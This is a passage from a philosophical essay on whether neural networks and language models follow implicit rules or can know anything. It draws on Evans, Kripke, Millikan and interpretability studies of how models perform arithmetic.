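According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, how close a match has to be depends on its use. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a precise one. How precision should be measured also depends on the purpose, so no single threshold makes an approximate rule good enough for all uses.

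They also admit that their approach assumes, without argument, that people can understand most of what matters to a model's behaviour. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* gives a reason to doubt this. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part. If a model's answers depended on thousands of small influences with nothing in common, there might be no rule short enough to state. The "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic is easier to understand than that, since researchers matched most of its important neurons to simple patterns.

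### Evans on why such states are not beliefs

Even a complete causal account of a network's behaviour might not show that it *knows* the rule. What people know can give them reasons for what they do. According to *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), one kind of explanation by reasons has to show a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. That assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which opaque AI models don't have. The paper recommends treating explanations of these models as causal, partly because talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

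Evans denied that the states he attributed to speakers were beliefs, even though speakers do have beliefs. He compared a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The person can refuse to eat the substance, keep it away from children or slip it into an enemy's soup. She can also combine her belief with others, and conclude that a neighbour who has eaten the substance needs a doctor, whereas the rat just avoids the food. Evans thought that a speaker's state for the name "a" was more like the rat's. It helps her to speak and understand her language but serves no other purpose, and it doesn't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones. She doesn't need the concepts that a theorist would use to describe it, such as denotation.

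Not everyone accepts this separation. Wright describes an alternative on which speakers implicitly believe the axioms of a theory of meaning, and psychologists have to find out which ones. Waights Hickman discusses a "cognitivist" view, according to which even implicit knowledge of meaning is genuine knowledge that reason can use. If that is right, Evans was wrong to exclude speakers' linguistic states from their beliefs, though his criterion could still be a good one for belief.

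The criterion gives different results for different rules in networks. In the recurrent network, the units that stored a subject's number only helped choose the verb, much as Evans would expect. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 worked in astronomical tables and journal references as well as in sums, but its job was always to supply a last digit.

Stored facts look more like beliefs. After Llama 3.3 70B learned a false baking temperature from many documents, it used the temperature in computer code and in safety rules for bakeries, a variety of use that the rat's state lacks. But nobody has shown that a single state was responsible for all these uses, and targeted edits to a fact often failed to carry over to its consequences. At present, the states with the best evidence for a common cause tend to be the ones least like beliefs.

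Budding leaves open whether following an implicit rule counts as knowledge. She notes that philosophers often link knowledge to justified true belief, and that knowing the capital of France seems to require the concepts of France and of a capital. Davies's test requires neither justification nor concepts. She sets these requirements aside and asks only what role such states play in causing a model's behaviour.

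### Whether a language model can know anything

In 2024 Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they linked to success at producing the right text in various tasks. They suggested that a model succeeds because it infers the structure of the task, and that this structure may reflect how things in the world cause one another. If so, a model might also have some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have, though they acknowledged that this took a leap of faith.

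Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that crediting language models with knowledge requires assuming that a model of something can turn into the thing it models, that finding statistical patterns can lead to an understanding of causes, and that language models are agents. They reject all three. In their view, a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it.

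Goddu and colleagues illustrate their argument about causes with someone who sees coloured lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red. After red, she can predict green without knowing that the colours come from a traffic light outside, or that they would disappear if it were switched off. Psychologists normally use the term "instrumental knowledge" only for what people and animals learn by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can provide such knowledge.

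A network trained on the lights could pass Davies's test, for example if one internal state tracked the position in the cycle. It would then follow an implicit rule about the order of the colours while having no information about the traffic light. The coin sorter also passes, and nobody thinks it knows the value of money. These cases support Goddu and colleagues insofar as they show that following an implicit rule isn't enough for knowledge. Yildirim and Paul would need to show more than that a network follows such a rule, and appropriate outputs alone don't establish even that.

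It is less clear that being a tool rules out knowledge. People breed and train sheepdogs to serve human purposes, yet a sheepdog knows where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog also has goals of its own and learns by acting. Their case would then depend on agency and on how a system learns, which vary between AI systems. Millière and Buckner point out that after chatbots have learned to predict text, developers train them further, partly on people's rankings of their responses. A model that learns by running code and checking whether it works gets at least some feedback about what its outputs change. The example of the lights doesn't settle what such a model could learn.

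Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, suggests more modestly that networks have a thin kind of know-how within the area of their training. He denies that they have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Michael Polanyi's sense, which involves having a body and intending something by what one does. He adds that a network's states don't count as tacit knowledge just because they are hard to inspect. Davies's test leads to the same conclusion on this last point, since an undiscovered process may turn out to be a memorised list.

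### Kripke's sceptic

Saying that a network follows a rule may also suggest that the rule determines what the network *ought* to do. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, described a sceptic who doubts that anything about a person could determine what that person ought to do. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5 this time.

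This resembles Quine's challenge about equivalent grammars. The same reply, that the two functions require different mechanisms, partly works for a network. A network that computed quus would need a state that registers whether a number has reached 57 and changes the answer if it has. Researchers could look for such a state and try to disable it. For modular addition, they can also check every possible sum.

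But Kripke's sceptic has another objection. A mechanism determines what a system *will* do, including when it goes wrong. GPT-J often gave sums that were exactly 10 too low or too high. Its mechanism explains these answers as well as the right ones, so one could say that GPT-J perfectly computes a strange function that differs from addition in those cases. To call those sums mistakes, we have to assume that GPT-J is supposed to add.

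Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. That works for the coin sorter, whose designer meant each hole to catch one kind of coin. It works less well for a language model, because its developers did not design the mechanism it uses to add and may not have thought about two-digit sums.

### Functions that come from training

The philosopher Ruth Millikan replied to Kripke in 1990 that natural selection can set a standard that nobody intended. When a male hoverfly sees a female, he turns to intercept her by an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. Indefinitely many rules fit the turns that hoverflies have made so far, but hoverflies have the mechanism that produces these turns because conforming to one of those rules brought their ancestors to females. The mechanism's function is therefore to produce turns that conform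 to that rule, and a fly that turns the wrong way fails by that standard even if most flies do the same.

Training might give the parts of a network functions, as natural selection does for the parts of a fly. The circles in Nanda and colleagues' network developed because they reduced its error on the training sums, so their function is plausibly to give the position of the sum. If damage made a circle give the wrong position, the circle would fail to do what training had shaped it to do.

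The sceptic can point out that this network trained on only 30% of the sums, and that a rule that agreed with addition on those sums but differed on the rest would have reduced the error just as much. A reply in Millikan's style would appeal to what explains the network's success. The network got its training sums right by combining angles, and it treats the other sums in the same way. One could still invent a strange description of "combining angles" that fits every case so far, but the same objection applies to any description of any mechanism, in physics as much as in computing, so it gives no special reason to doubt rules in networks.

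A more practical difficulty for language models is that training rewards predicting text, not stating the truth. In a story about a pupil who always forgets to carry, the most likely text after "36 + 59 =" is "85". A model that writes "85" there has done what its original training rewarded, although the sum is wrong. If a user asks a chatbot for the same sum, "85" is a mistake, because developers also train chatbots to be helpful and honest. The same network can therefore have several functions, and whether an output is a mistake depends on which of them applies.

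### Mistakes inside the network

Researchers can sometimes tell what kind of error a network has made. Millière and Buckner apply to language models the distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion. A system can have an ability and still perform badly because of other factors. The recurrent network's agreement errors may have been failures of performance, since its long-range units usually still held the right number. Fixing such errors requires a different repair from fixing those of a network that never encoded the subject's number.

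Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, define representation so that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses this information, and the pattern can *misrepresent*. To test the last condition, researchers insert the pattern where the property is absent and check whether the model treats the input as having the property. Replacing Claude's feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9 fits this description because the model then predicted a year as if the numbers had ended in 9 and 9.

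The swap shows what the inserted feature does, but calling the result a misrepresentation assumes that the feature is supposed to stand for 9 and 9. A sceptic could say that it stands for "9 and 9, or whatever else activates it", in which case it could never misrepresent anything. The standard for misrepresentation again has to come from outside the swap, most plausibly from the feature's function in the model's training texts.

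People who follow a rule can also use it to check themselves. Somebody who gets 85 for 36 + 59 may recheck the sum, notice that they forgot to carry the 1, and correct the answer. A language model can do something similar if it writes out its working and goes through it again, but it is then using a rule stated in its text. This need not be the rule it originally used to add, as Claude's mistaken account of its own sum showed.
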